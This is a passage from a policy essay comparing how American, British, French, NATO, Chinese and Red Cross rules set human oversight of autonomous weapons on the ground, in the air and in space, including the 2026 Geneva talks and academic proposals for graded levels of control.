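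| Satellite that shoots at an approaching satellite | Space | Unclear | A satellite may or may not be a "vehicle" |
| Satellite that dodges debris | Space | Not covered | It carries no weapon |

The two attack drones might be the same aircraft with different software settings. A ground robot and an aerial drone that both search for people would need the same approval. The directive distinguishes weapons by what they attack, whether they are defending something, and who selects the target.

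Those lines still affect the domains unequally. Much of what forces are likely to do to satellites is jamming, which falls under the exemption for non-lethal force. That exemption is the most lenient because, unlike those for defensive weapons, it does not require a supervising operator. If the weapons that the Space Force disclosed in September are jammers, as Dinner suspects, they could in principle choose their own targets without senior review.

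One argument for this leniency is that operators can stop jamming as soon as someone discovers a mistake. But "non-lethal" describes what happens to the satellite, and the exemption has no test for deaths on the ground. A jammer could therefore get less scrutiny than an armed robot even if it put more lives at risk. The exclusion of cyber capabilities has a similar effect, because a cyberattack on the ground stations that serve a whole satellite network would fall outside the directive, though other rules may cover it.

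Lawyers could argue either way about whether the exemption for uncrewed systems covers a satellite that shoots in its own defence. The exemption mentions "vehicles and/or vessels", whereas the glossary's list that includes space refers to "platforms", so it is unclear whether a satellite counts as a vehicle. Even if it does, the weapon must have an operator who can intervene in time, and a satellite has none between ground contacts. The Space Force would then need senior approval or a reliable link before letting it shoot.

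The closest thing to a rule about domains is that an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or "intended operational environments" change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Moving a gun from a warship to a satellite would surely require a new review, and moving a robot from an empty desert to a city might too, even though it would stay on the ground.

### What changed after 2012

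The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) let forces use supervised autonomous weapons for local defence without senior review, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". Campaigners and journalists sometimes describe the directive as a ban on machines that choose to kill people, but senior officials could approve such weapons. The 2023 version reaches much the same result by limiting the exemption from review to weapons that target equipment.

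The newer text uses "operator" where the old one used "human operator", but the meaning is the same because both versions define an operator as a person.

The changes to the defensive exemption matter more. In 2012 it covered weapons protecting crewed bases and weapons aboard crewed platforms. The 2023 version added the defence of uncrewed vehicles and networked defence, in which the weapon may be away from what it protects. Both additions suit a battlefield with many drones, but they also exempt more weapons from senior review.

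The old version also required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if they lost contact, they could not start selecting targets that no authorised person had chosen. The 2023 text has no equivalent sentence. A weapon designed to begin choosing targets when jammed would now count as autonomous and would usually need approval from three senior officials. The protection therefore depends on those officials' judgement instead of a clear design rule, and they may face strong pressure to approve such weapons if an enemy is jamming communications widely.

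This is probably the most important change for the comparison between domains. Communication links can fail on the ground, in the air and in space, and the old rule was the same for all three. The new text lets officials set different rules. That could be sensible if they let a drone that has lost its link finish its attack on a marked tank but forbid it to look for another. It could also lead to looser rules wherever links are worst, regardless of the target.

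### What the overdue update could change

NSPM-11 requires the update to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to keep or remove the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its own standard is that AI should be controllable, meaning people can monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed".

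A person on the loop would pass a test of controllability. Arguably, a person who reads the system's records the morning after an attack and changes its settings would also pass, although that would be too late to help anyone the system had already shot. If the Pentagon rewrote the directive around controllability alone, it could permit much less supervision during an attack while still claiming that people were in control.

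Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum, warning that a rapid update could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked how the department would limit the risks if it cut testing, sped up deployment or reduced the scope for human judgement. The Patriot shootings of 2003 make this a reasonable worry even for someone who cares only about his own side. Patriot's tests had at least revealed its misclassification problem, and a rushed programme might skip such tests.

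The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would instead make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, said this would be a "big change". The Senate's version contains more detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, but its path through the full Congress is uncertain, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

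The House proposal addresses a gap in the 2023 directive, which covers software that finds and ranks targets when it is part of a weapon. The same software on a computer at headquarters may not count as a weapon system, although attacks based on its target lists can kill just as many people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing the gap by treating the whole sequence from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more modest update.

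If a wider definition required three senior officials to approve every program that sorts satellite images or suggests a route, they would soon be approving them without reading the paperwork. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by including software that proposes specific targets in the definition and excluding software that plans deliveries.

### The revised targeting doctrine

Doctrine is official guidance on how forces should fight. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on joint targeting, the process the services use to decide together what to attack. The new version is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg News reviewed the new version and described it in a June report, which NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

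A new chapter on the future contrasts today's practice, in which a human initiates actions, with systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Such systems would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter also predicts that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The same document warns forces against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever tool they use. An appendix adds that automation is no substitute for human thinking.

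A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The reply and the chapter may both be accurate, since the reply is about the present and the chapter is about a possible future. But the reply's accuracy depends on which decisions are "critical" and on what the official counts as AI. The Patriot missile defence system has been able to select and engage targets in automatic mode since the 1980s, so the official either did not count it as AI or was not thinking of missile defence.

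A general prediction about "the speed of future warfare" leaves out how much decision time varies between and within domains. Unless the unpublished text allows for this, planners could use the urgency of missile defence to justify automating strikes that could wait.

AI could also slow down a bad attack. The revision added material on reducing civilian harm, weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg could not establish whether the war had influenced the text. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare a proposed target with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Like the system that might have stopped Ramos's Rangers from shooting their own men, this software would check a human decision, and it would work equally well for a bomb, a rocket or an armed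 robot.

The Pentagon has also been arguing about human control with Anthropic, whose AI runs on the department's classified networks. Anthropic insisted that the technology was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. NSPM-11 now requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. This requirement is sensible when the system is shooting down missiles, since switching it off could kill people. It also means that limits on autonomous weapons have to come from the government, whose own rules are under revision.

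### The services and their separate plans

The Army, Air Force and Space Force must all follow Directive 3000.09, but each can write stricter rules for itself, and their planning documents have differed in tone. In its 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, the Air Force expected people to move increasingly from in the loop to on the loop, where they would monitor how machines carried out certain decisions. The Army was more cautious in its 2017 strategy for robotic and autonomous systems, promising to seek human control over all of them by keeping people either in the loop or on it.

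The Space Force's 2025 data and AI action plan has four lines of effort, covering governance, culture, adoption and partnerships. Neither these nor General Schiess's September remarks on orbital weapons settle who approves an attack on a satellite.

There is too little evidence to conclude that ground forces want the most human control and space forces say the least about it, although the documents slightly suggest this pattern. The Air Force plan came out three years before the directive and eight years before the Army strategy, so the difference may reflect the date more than the domain. The Army's promise is also compatible with Patriot's automatic mode, because a crew that supervises the system is on the loop.

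More recent Army guidance emphasizes speed. On 1 October 2026, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the service to create a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and to accelerate several kinds of autonomous system by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. These include resupply boats and "autonomous fires", which suggests weapons such as artillery and rockets. The summary does not specify a level of human oversight for either. An unarmed boat would fall outside the directive, but a rocket launcher that selected its own targets would probably need approval from the three officials. With both on the same schedule, the launcher could be delayed or its review rushed.

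Other recent rules divide weapons by function. A memorandum that Hegseth issued in the autumn speeds up approvals for counter-drone weapons, whichever service operates them. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 10 November that he had reissued the memorandum with corrections. According to the department's announcement, republished by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lawyers have about ten days to review a weapon once they have the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a change creates a new risk.

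Officials who deny a request to use a counter-drone weapon must give their reasons in writing and send them to a joint task force. The announcement mentions no matching duty for officials who approve one, so approving a request is easier than denying it, whatever its merits. This bias toward approval may be acceptable for a device that drops a net on a small drone, but it is more worrying for a gun near an airport. The memorandum does not change the rules on operating these weapons, so it affects oversight before the weapons are operated, not who approves a shot.

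### One command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered work on drones and robots. Owen West, who is on leave as director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, leads the team designing it, called Project Agincourt. The team plans to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January and have the command partly operational by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

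Sources disagree about whether creating a new combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services, requires a law. Vincent writes that it does. According to National Law Review, the president can create one under existing authority if he notifies Congress, although the Senate would have to confirm the commander and special powers over money might need legislation. A Senate bill would authorise a similar command with its own budget.

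The approved mission is to build affordable uncrewed forces quickly and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy weapons for less than they cost the enemy. As Vincent reports it, the mission includes nothing about human oversight. The new commander would still have to obey Directive 3000.09, which forbids combatant commanders from using a weapon that the directive does not exempt without the necessary approval.

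A single command would make separate rules for ground and air harder to maintain. In the 45-day defence of the Ukrainian intersection, aerial drones found the attackers and a ground robot shot them. If the air rule let software select targets and the ground rule did not, commanders would have to decide which rule applied when a drone selected a target for a ground robot to shoot. A single headquarters would probably write one rule for the whole operation.

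A common rule could be an improvement, because a fault in one drone's software could prompt a check of every robot that uses the same program, and operators could learn one set of procedures. The danger is that the command would base the rule on the easiest case. Interceptor drones that attack other drones are cheap, useful and mostly harmless to people, so the command may well form its habits around them. A rule that works for them would be reckless for a robot that attacks infantry.

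West and his deputy, Max Strasiser, wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the military buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. If the command measures performance by targets destroyed per dollar, a system that waits to identify a person will score worse than one that fires at once. To reward good judgement, the command would also have to count wrongful attacks, and perhaps correct decisions not to fire.

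West and Strasiser also want each theatre to choose its own mix of machines, because the Pacific and Europe present different problems. Their proposal concerns equipment, but oversight could sensibly vary by theatre too. An armed boat far out in the Pacific has few civilians around it, while one running the same software in a European harbour would be among ferries and fishing boats.

U.S. Space Command keeps authority over weapons in orbit, and the public plans for the new command concern drones and robots. The United States could therefore end up with one set of oversight habits for ground and air and another for space, simply because different generals are in charge.

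## What other governments and international bodies say

The American directive sets no separate standard for space, but France has considered the ethics of space defence separately. Its defence ministry's ethics committee, made up of eighteen civilians and officers, gave an opinion on autonomous weapons in 2021 and another on space defence in 2022.

### France's separate opinion on space

The committee advised France to give up fully autonomous lethal weapons. SDQuébec's *De nouvelles règles éthiques pour encadrer les armes autonomes* (2021) lists its reasons: such weapons would break the chain of command, conflict with the constitutional principle that the state must keep its armed force freely at its disposal, offer no assurance of complying with the law of war, and go against military ethics. The reasons about command and the constitution would apply even to a weapon that never hit the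 wrong target, whether in space or on the ground. The committee accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions, provided that commanders set their tasks and limits.

The Comité d'éthique de la défense asks in its *Avis sur l'éthique de la défense spatiale* (2022) whether space is a setting for conflict like any other, or whether its physical characteristics call for stricter conditions than the law of war imposes. It concludes that space creates new problems but can never justify disregarding the basic principles that govern armed force. In its view, only military personnel under military command may carry out space operations that use force or are meant to avoid using it, and commanders must keep responsibility for tracking, classifying, recognising, targeting and neutralising objects, in peacetime as well as in war.

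The opinion does not discuss AI, but one passage applies to it. The committee notes that engineers can design satellites to detect an approaching object, identify it and react, and it requires the chain of command to have complete control over the assessment of the situation. A satellite that moved aside by itself could probably meet this requirement if an officer had approved the manoeuvre in advance, but probably not one that classified the approach as an attack and fired by itself.

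Where the committee treats space differently, it asks for more care. Because of debris, it wants "redoubled" attention to the effects of military action. It warns that a spacecraft's approach does not prove an attack, and that disabling a satellite used by rescue services could put lives at risk. It also wants the armed forces to consider the psychological effects of fighting at such a distance. The American directive exempts non-lethal jammers from senior review, whether or not their use could lead to deaths on the ground.

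This opinion is the clearest evidence that a government's advisers have considered space separately, and they concluded that the same principles of command apply there as everywhere else. But it is only advisory, and it does not specify how much software may do under a commander's responsibility, which is the difficult question when a satellite is out of contact.

The committee's later *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* puts AI used in or for military operations under the same legal regime. It sets apart only military medicine, where AI must follow medical ethics. This distinction is based on function, since a medic might use the same program in a trench or on an aircraft.

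### Britain and the meaning of context

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The context could include the domain, but equally the target, the civilians nearby or the time available. Setting limits before launch could also count as involvement.

At a UK House of Lords hearing, a questioner suggested that a system for a ship's self-defence "in quite an obvious battle scenario" could have almost full autonomy, because it could comply with the law relatively easily. That makes sense for a ship under missile attack on an empty ocean, but less so where civilian aircraft are nearby. The crew of the USS Vincennes also thought they were defending their ship when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, in a strait that airliners crossed every day.

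The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as JSP 936, contains more detailed rules. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives the directive's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and compares it with the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither phrase specifies whether a person must monitor a satellite.

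The British standard also affects what counts as a fully autonomous weapon. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the UK Government said it had no fully autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility and accountability. By this definition, a missile that chooses its own target after launch isn't fully autonomous if the government considers the human involvement before launch appropriate.

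UNA-UK, which supports the United Nations, pointed out early on that the phrase did not rule out lethal force in some contexts with no human in the loop. In Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the government's decision to draw a line at all, but wanted more detail about where it was.

Four years later, the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that British ministers were re-examining the principle that humans must always choose the targets of lethal weapons. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required". He argued that adversaries would not care about having a human in the loop. He said this was consistent with current policy and that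 some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

Carns is probably right about the policy. The 2022 standard never required a person to choose every target, although Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) also said officials were considering lifting such a requirement. Ministers could allow much more autonomy without rewording the policy, by deciding that human involvement before launch is enough in more contexts.

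His reason is weaker. An attack by large numbers of autonomous drones is a good reason to automate the defence against them. But the enemy's lack of scruples does not make it easier to tell whether a man in a doorway is a fighter. If Britain relaxed its standard because of an adversary's behaviour, it could end up relaxing it for every target in every domain.

Official statements have kept the original wording. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, said in an April answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026) that the ministry ruled out autonomous capabilities without context-appropriate human involvement. His February answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026), applied the same requirement to any system that supports targeting. That includes software used at headquarters, which the American directive may not cover. According to UA.News' *UK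 backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, Pollard was still using the phrase after the United Nations conference in November.

The UK may issue more detailed rules. Its government began reviewing its regulations on uncrewed and autonomous military systems in February, and the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) promises clear frameworks for dependable AI and its responsible use. The plan has separate chapters on spending for land, air and space, but it puts £1.8 billion into a Digital Targeting Web that will connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all three. That would make separate rules for each domain hard to apply, as would the planned American command for autonomous warfare.

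### NATO and China

In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. None of them differs between ground, air and space operations. Reliability comes closest to depending on the setting, because it requires developers to define what a system is for and test it for that use. A program tested on tanks in open country would need new tests before an army used it in a town.

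NATO's principle of governability requires appropriate interaction between people and machines, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles do not cover how operators should do this with a satellite that is out of contact. NATO members also keep their own national rules, so British and American crews working together could follow different standards.

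China's position looks strict but would ban very little. In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations talks, it described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one with five features:

1. It is lethal.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills regardless of the conditions or the target.
5. It learns and expands its abilities in ways that exceed human expectations.

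The paper seems to mean that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. If so, the ban would cover only weapons that hardly any general would want. It would not have covered LOCAAS, an American weapon that searched for missile launchers, because LOCAAS attacked only what matched its library of targets. It would also not cover a satellite jammer, which is not lethal in the usual sense.

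China's paper sets a much more demanding standard for acceptable weapons. They must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. An armed satellite that is out of contact with the ground would fail that test, as would a drone that finishes its attack after jamming cuts its link. Many weapons are therefore neither acceptable nor unacceptable under China's definitions. The position doesn't vary by domain, but the requirement to be able to suspend a weapon at any time is hardest to meet where communications are worst.

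### How the Red Cross limits fall on ground, air and space

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons broadly. A witness using the same definition in evidence to the UK Parliament said it covers warship air defences, active protection systems on tanks, and mines. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest.

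In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states restrict the use of autonomous weapons. States should limit the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature, and limit how long a weapon operates, over what area and on what scale. They should also limit the situations in which they use it, for example to places without civilians, and make sure that a person can supervise the weapon and step in.

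The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would affect ground warfare most, because that is where weapons most often aim at individuals. The Financial Times reports that Ukraine's Saker Scout drone uses computer vision to find 47 preset categories of military equipment, as well as infantry. Under the proposal, Ukraine would have to stop the drone from targeting infantry autonomously but might be able to let it keep targeting tanks. The ban would cover aircraft like this drone because it depends on the target, not on where the weapon operates.

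The limits on area and duration also bear more heavily on populated ground. Let $r$ be the number of civilian vehicles or boats that enter each square kilometre per hour, $A$ the area the weapon searches, and $t$ the time it spends searching. The expected number of civilian arrivals during the search is

$$N = r\,A\,t$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule allowed a search only while $N$ stayed below one. LOCAAS could search about 160 square kilometres. If two civilian vehicles an hour entered each square kilometre near a town, and one boat every thousand hours entered each square kilometre of remote ocean, the longest permitted searches would be

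$$t_{\text{town}} = \frac{1}{2 \times 160}\ \text{h} \approx 11\ \text{s} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{ocean}} = \frac{1}{0.001 \times 160}\ \text{h} \approx 6\ \text{h}$$

Near the town, a commander could get half an hour by shrinking the area to one square kilometre. An empty desert would be treated nearly the same as the ocean. The Red Cross has not proposed a number like this, but the example shows that one rule can be very strict in one place and lenient in another without mentioning either.

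An area limit works only if the weapon can accurately determine its position. On 7 May, two Ukrainian drones accidentally hit an oil facility in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. According to the Financial Times, the Latvian military discussed one theory that the drones had been heading for a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, possibly after jamming disrupted them. If so, a programmed boundary might have stopped the attack, but it could also have failed if jamming gave the drones a false position.

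The limits give mixed results in space:

| Red Cross limit | Robot hunting infantry in a village | Drone hunting Gerans in closed airspace | Satellite attacking a communications satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people as targets | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Only objects that are military by nature | Fails | Passes | Fails if civilians use the satellite too |
| No civilians present | Usually fails | Passes if the ground below is empty | Passes in orbit, but people on Earth may depend on it |
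| A person can step in | Passes with a working link | Passes with a working link | Fails between ground contacts |

A satellite that carries both military and civilian messages may become a lawful target because of how the enemy uses it, but it isn't military by nature. The Red Cross limit would therefore bar autonomous weapons from attacking many satellites that a human commander could lawfully attack. It would not protect missile-warning satellites, which are clearly military by nature. The limits are mainly meant to protect people from the weapon itself and don't address the risk of nuclear escalation, so a space power would need another rule for that.

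The line between people and objects is as awkward here as in the American directive, because a weapon that attacks tanks also kills their crews. An army using a weapon that attacked motorcycles could claim that it was aiming at the machine and not the rider. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would exclude most motorcycles, so the ban works much better with the other restrictions than alone.

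### The dispute in Geneva

The main United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block one. In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to agree on elements of a possible instrument by the end of 2026.

The most political question is how to describe the human role. "Meaningful human control" implies a minimum that every use of force must meet. The rival phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", allows the human role to shrink when circumstances justify it, without specifying a minimum. The United States has long preferred "judgment" to "control".

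Supporters of a meaningful control requirement and supporters of a context-based standard may disagree less about particular weapons than their slogans suggest. Most on both sides would probably accept a supervised battery that shoots down missiles by itself. They would disagree more about a drone that searches a town for infantry. A requirement of meaningful control could forbid the drone everywhere, whereas a context-based standard would often let the government that wants to use it decide. A treaty could reduce this problem by listing the contexts that require more control. Without such a list, a government could interpret "context" as the domain, the target or how much its army wants to win.

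According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, one delegation at consultations in early 2026 wanted to prohibit unpredictable weapons and weapons that allowed for neither version of the human role. Others complained that the draft no longer included agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. That omission would matter in every domain, because a person can't sensibly limit where a weapon operates without knowing how it will behave there.

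WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted just over 40 states in favour of negotiating from the draft at the start of the March session and over 70 by the end, after a group of African states joined. France and Germany backed the draft early, while Britain stayed silent, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) put the total at over 70, including 66 members of the convention.

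The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair later told a preparatory meeting recorded by the United Nations. Adopting the report did not settle every point. In the group's closing session, also recorded by the United Nations, Turkey's delegate praised the chair for bringing the work to "the threshold of consensus" and added, "We're almost there."

The convention's review conference then met in Geneva in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled,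 and that negotiations on the last night ran past 4 a.m.

The compromise on 21 November gives a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. A News reports that the Red Cross also pointed to 163 states that had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. A few members can block treaty negotiations in Geneva, even though they can't stop the Assembly from adopting a resolution.

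Britain's position shifted slightly in November, when it joined the consensus on an instrument that could become binding. It had previously rejected new binding rules because it considered existing law sufficient, according to an answer published by Parallel Parliament. Under the mandate, as UA.News describes it, states will examine how existing law applies to these weapons, what measures they need to carry it out, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. The mandate does not divide this work by domain, but the experts could still discuss how communications or civilian presence differ between settings.

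### Weapons in orbit fall between two sets of talks

The Geneva talks define autonomous weapons by what the weapons do, so the definition does not exclude a weapon for being in orbit. But the talks concern *lethal* autonomous weapons, and a satellite that jams or damages another satellite usually kills nobody directly. A government could therefore argue that the talks do not cover its orbital weapons.

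Space-security talks have focused on debris and weapons in orbit rather than human oversight. In December 2022 the General Assembly called on states to stop testing missiles that destroy satellites because of the debris, which is the same whether a person or a computer fires the missile. China and Russia have proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space, which they revised in 2014. The Comité d'éthique de la défense notes that the United States and France oppose it as unverifiable and at odds with its sponsors' behaviour. The draft would ban weapons in orbit however closely people supervised them, so it offers no guidance on supervising weapons already there.

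Other space talks have concentrated on rules of behaviour, such as avoiding dangerous approaches and harmful interference. Such rules could limit autonomous satellites in practice. If states agreed that no satellite should come within a certain distance of another without warning, engineers could program that distance into their own satellites, and owners would have better grounds for treating an unannounced approach as suspicious. But a satellite could keep to the agreed distance and still autonomously jam another, and it is unclear which of the two sets of talks would deal with that.

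## Should oversight be set by domain or by something else?

The American directive, the British policy and NATO's principles each apply one standard on the ground, in the air and in space. There is still a good case for giving each domain its own rule.

### The case for domain rules

A rule such as "a person approves every shot from a ground robot" is simple enough for a tired sergeant to remember. Instructors can drill it, and inspectors can check whether soldiers followed it. A standard such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" is much harder to enforce, because two officers can read it differently and both claim to have met it.

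A crude rule can also work better than a better standard that people apply badly. Suppose a domain rule sets the wrong level of oversight in 10 percent of missions. A flexible standard would always be right if commanders applied it perfectly, but they misjudge 15 percent of missions. The domain rule then causes fewer errors, and its errors are easier to predict.

Domain rules also suit the way armed forces are organised. Armies, air forces and space forces mostly train their people and test their equipment separately, so rules written by each service would come from people who know its machines.

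The domains also differ on average. A ground robot usually has more civilians around it than a fighter does, and a satellite is more likely to be out of contact. The available safeguards differ as well. Boulanin and colleagues note that forces can declare and enforce exclusion zones for civilian ships and aircraft, while on land they may need barriers, warning signs and voice warnings. A child may wander into a closed area that an airline would normally avoid.

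Domain is only a proxy for the factors that matter for oversight. Proxies are useful when the real thing is hard to observe, as when car insurers charge young drivers more because they can't easily see how carefully each one drives. But a military mission planner usually knows what the weapon may attack, roughly how much time an operator will have, and how reliable the link is. Once the planner knows that the target is a rocket in flight, knowing that the launcher is on a tank adds little.

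Rules set by domain would also accumulate exceptions. The ground rule would need an exception for active protection systems, the air rule for drones that attack houses, and the space rule for missile-warning satellites. Each exception would depend on a target or a consequence, so the domain would have very little effect on how much oversight was required.

### Six weapons compared

Comparing two weapons from each domain gives a rough test of the proxy. The scores below, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), are judgements, not measurements. They assume that the robot guards a road civilians use, the fighter attacks other aircraft, and both space weapons are in orbit.

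| Weapon | Time to decide | Reliable link | People at risk from a mistake | Chance of undoing a mistake | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed ground robot | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Active protection on a tank | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Uncrewed fighter | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Missile-defence battery | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Satellite jammer | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Space-based interceptor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

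The tank and the battery score 3 for their links because their crews are in or near them. The jammer scores 3 for undoing a mistake because it can stop transmitting, but only 2 for people at risk because of its effect on emergency services.

These six weapons make three pairs that share a domain and twelve pairs that don't. If the domain were a good proxy, weapons that share one should have much closer scores. The average gaps are:

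| Feature | Same domain | Different domains |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Reliable link | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| People at risk | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Chance of undoing a mistake | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Risk of escalation | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| All five added together | 4.67 | 4.83 |

Two weapons from the same domain are barely more alike than two from different domains. Decision time varies more within domains than between them. The people at risk and the chance of undoing a mistake also vary more within domains, but only slightly. Communication links and the risk of escalation do vary mainly by domain, but in space, poor links make live supervision harder while the risk of escalation makes it more valuable.

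The totals are too close to be strong evidence. If the jammer were on the ground beside its crew, and counted as a space weapon only because of its target, its link score would rise to 3. The average gap would then be 5.33 within domains and 4.50 between them. Adding the scores also gives all five features equal weight, which is open to dispute.

A defender of domain rules can also object that contrasting examples exaggerate how much systems vary within a domain. If an army owned a thousand armed robots and ten tanks with active protection systems, a rule written for the robots would fit nearly everything it had. That is a fair reason to start with domain, but the ten tank crews would still need an exception because their systems shoot at rockets.

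### A strict default with agreed exceptions

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) start from a strict rule for every weapon and let states negotiate exceptions. Whatever the weapon, they want human control to ensure that a person can catch the machine's mistakes, that somebody remains criminally responsible for a war crime, and that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives.

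They use five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks while a person supervises and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation.

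Only levels 1 and 2 would be allowed by default. If-then rules would set the exceptions, based on what the weapon is doing, where it operates and how it works. "Where" mainly means who and what is nearby, so an empty desert and the high seas could get the same treatment. Level 3 might be enough there even for attacks on people, since someone would still check whether the enemy was wounded or surrendering. It might also be enough for a target that people had already chosen during planning. Level 4 would be allowed only for weapons that defend against objects. Weapons that learn, swarm or search for a long time would tend to need stricter control because they are less predictable.

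Amoroso and Tamburrini reject level 5 unless the limits on time and area are so tight that a person really chooses the target. They cite Brimstone, a British missile that can search a "kill box" and attack what it finds there. An early version could only work this way, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

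The exact wording of an exception can change which weapons it covers. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini gave an earlier version of their exception, which offered level 4 to weapons defending "human-occupied sites or vehicles". Read literally, that would cover a gun that shoots at people approaching a base, but not one that protects an empty robot from rockets. The 2021 wording reverses both results and is probably better, since the gun protecting the robot threatens far fewer people.

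Active protection systems don't fit neatly into either version, because they intercept too quickly for anyone to abort. As under the American directive, they would comply only if the crew's ability to switch them off afterwards counted as supervision.

The most serious difficulty is that exceptions need international agreement, which any member of the Geneva talks can block. If the strict default took effect before states had agreed on the exceptions, a battery protecting a city could not lawfully fire in automatic mode, so countries that face missile attacks would probably refuse to join. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that states could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but the countries that build most of these weapons might then stay out. A government could also adopt the model by itself, but it could then rewrite its own exceptions, which is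 the weakness Amoroso and Tamburrini see in relying on national reviews.

### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its operator

Boulanin and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross, don't rank levels of control. They combine three types of measure:

- **The weapon.** Users limit its targets, search area, operating time and destructive effect, and give it a way to shut down if something goes wrong.
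- **Its surroundings.** Users keep civilians and other protected people away, or use the weapon only where there are none.
- **The operator.** Trained people supervise the weapon and can intervene where necessary.

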